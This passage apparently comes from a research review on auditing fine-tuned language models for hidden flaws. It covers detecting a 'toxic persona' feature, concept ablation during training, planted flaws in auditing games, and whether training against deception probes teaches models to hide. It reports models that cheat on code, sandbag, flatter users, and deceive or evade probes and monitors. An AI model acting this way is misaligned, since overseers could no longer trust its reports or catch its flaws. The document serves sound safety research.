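The OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The model began to give harmful answers when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5 percent bad examples, when the model still scored zero on the test for harmful answers.

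The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. In both cases, the main test gave no reason to investigate, but someone watching the feature would have had one.

However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. They repeated the first step of the search without the 44 questions, looking only at how the features' activity changed on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person would have had to recognise which of the 100 were worrying, and the researchers didn't repeat the rest of the search this way.

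In the study, the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from normal ones. But it might also rise in a harmless model, such as one fine-tuned to write dialogue for villains. Researchers would need to test many kinds of harmless fine-tuning to know how often the feature gives false alarms.

The flaw was easy to remove in this case. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced harmful answers to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. The unrelated good examples seem to have suppressed the broader behaviour but left more of the original habit in place.

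### Removing a concept during training

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning a bad generalisation by adding examples of the right behaviour in new situations, but they may not know which situations will matter. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which doesn't require such examples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the method as removing labelled concept directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning.

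Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on code that may contain security holes. The developer first finds directions in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts, and decides which are unwanted, such as the toxic persona. In every forward pass during training, the software removes the unwanted direction and lets the model finish. For a direction v of length one, the calculation is:

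h(new) = h − (v · h) v

Here v · h measures how far the activation h extends along v. If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then v · h is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The software subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and gets (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't extend along v.

The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, as in ordinary training. A stronger toxic persona can't reduce those errors while the software is removing its direction, so the model has to learn the task another way. After training, the software stops removing the direction. If the method has worked, the model has learned to write the code without becoming malicious towards users who ask about something else.

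A related experiment on medical text supports the idea that it matters which concepts developers remove. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to guide the fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes. Blocking features that reflected artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

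Concept ablation also had only a limited effect when Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used it to try to stop fine-tuning from leaving obvious signs of its subject in a model's activations. Casademunt helped with the test, so the researchers are unlikely to have misapplied the method. However, preventing these signs is a different task from preventing bad behaviour.

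The method depends on someone finding and labelling the right directions. If the model represents a malicious character in several ways and the developer removes only one, training can strengthen the others. Removing a direction can also hide information that the model needs for the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes an alternative that finds the direction without labels, from the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. It then alters the training updates so that the model doesn't learn the misleading connection but can still use the concept. For example, an image model could still recognise fingers without learning to use them to identify fish.

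### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with planted flaws or habits, including some that gave risky financial advice and others trained on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and the version from before this training on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the difference between their activations. This average often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the texts had nothing to do with it.

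Training on lists of numbers gave one model a preference for cats. When researchers amplified the difference this training had made inside the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response included a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given such clues and allowed five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without the clues did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

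Ordinary training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. The researchers think narrow training leaves them because all the examples share a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the traces, and the agents could then no longer reliably identify the subject. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted belief. A tool that works on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a side effect of how researchers planted the flaw.

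AuditBench partly addresses this objection by varying the training. Half of the training examples for its conversation-trained models were ordinary conversations, and those models were harder to audit than the ones trained only on documents. But in both cases, researchers deliberately added the flaws to a finished model. Emergent misalignment is somewhat more natural, because researchers trained the model on bad advice and it developed a wider malice that they had not taught it. Even so, the OpenAI researchers describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce it at will, and only had to compare the model with a slightly earlier version.

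In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that directly training a model to sandbag may hide the behaviour better than if it had arisen by accident. A model that had worked out a reason to sandbag might reveal it in its written reasoning, but theirs had no need to reason about it. Interpretability tools have also helped explain natural flaws, such as the tendency of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English messages in Russian, but nobody had taught the model to hide that flaw, and its users could see that something was wrong.

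Success rates from auditing games are therefore poor estimates of how often auditors will find flaws that arise naturally, and they could be too high or too low. Comparing tools on the same models is more useful, but the results can still depend on how the flaws were planted, as they did in AuditBench.

### Could training teach a model to hide?

Developers may be tempted to train a model against an internal signal that can reveal deception, for example by lowering the model's reward whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by deceiving people less, or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe gives the same low reading in both cases, so a low reading after such training is weaker evidence of honesty.

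AuditBench provides some indirect evidence. Its researchers penalised models for what they wrote, never for what their activations showed. Yet tools for examining the models' internals helped the auditing agents when the training against confessions was weaker and slightly hindered them when it was stronger. The stronger training might have made the relevant information harder to read from the activations. Or the information may still have been there, but the agents couldn't confirm it because the models had become better at denying it in conversation.

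Some researchers think training against a monitor can work. Schmidt Sciences lists it among promising ways to reduce deception, provided the method is robust. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector to recognise answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes, and uses it to limit the reward for them. The detector reads the reward model's activations, which the model in training can't change directly, though it could learn to produce answers that the detector misses.

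In that study, improving the detector raised its average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82. With the improved detector, the trained model showed less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), scoring 36.4 instead of 40.6, and less cheating on code, scoring 18.4 instead of 26.2. These figures compare versions of the detector, and don't show whether the remaining cheating had become harder to detect.

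Developers can also use a signal to find the cause of a problem without making the signal part of the reward. If the toxic persona feature becomes more active during training, they can look for bad training examples, remove them and train again. The model then gets no direct reward for a low reading. But if developers try many versions and release the one with the lowest reading, they might still pick a model whose flaw the tool can't detect. They might notice the flaw with a second measure that they don't use in training or in choosing between versions.
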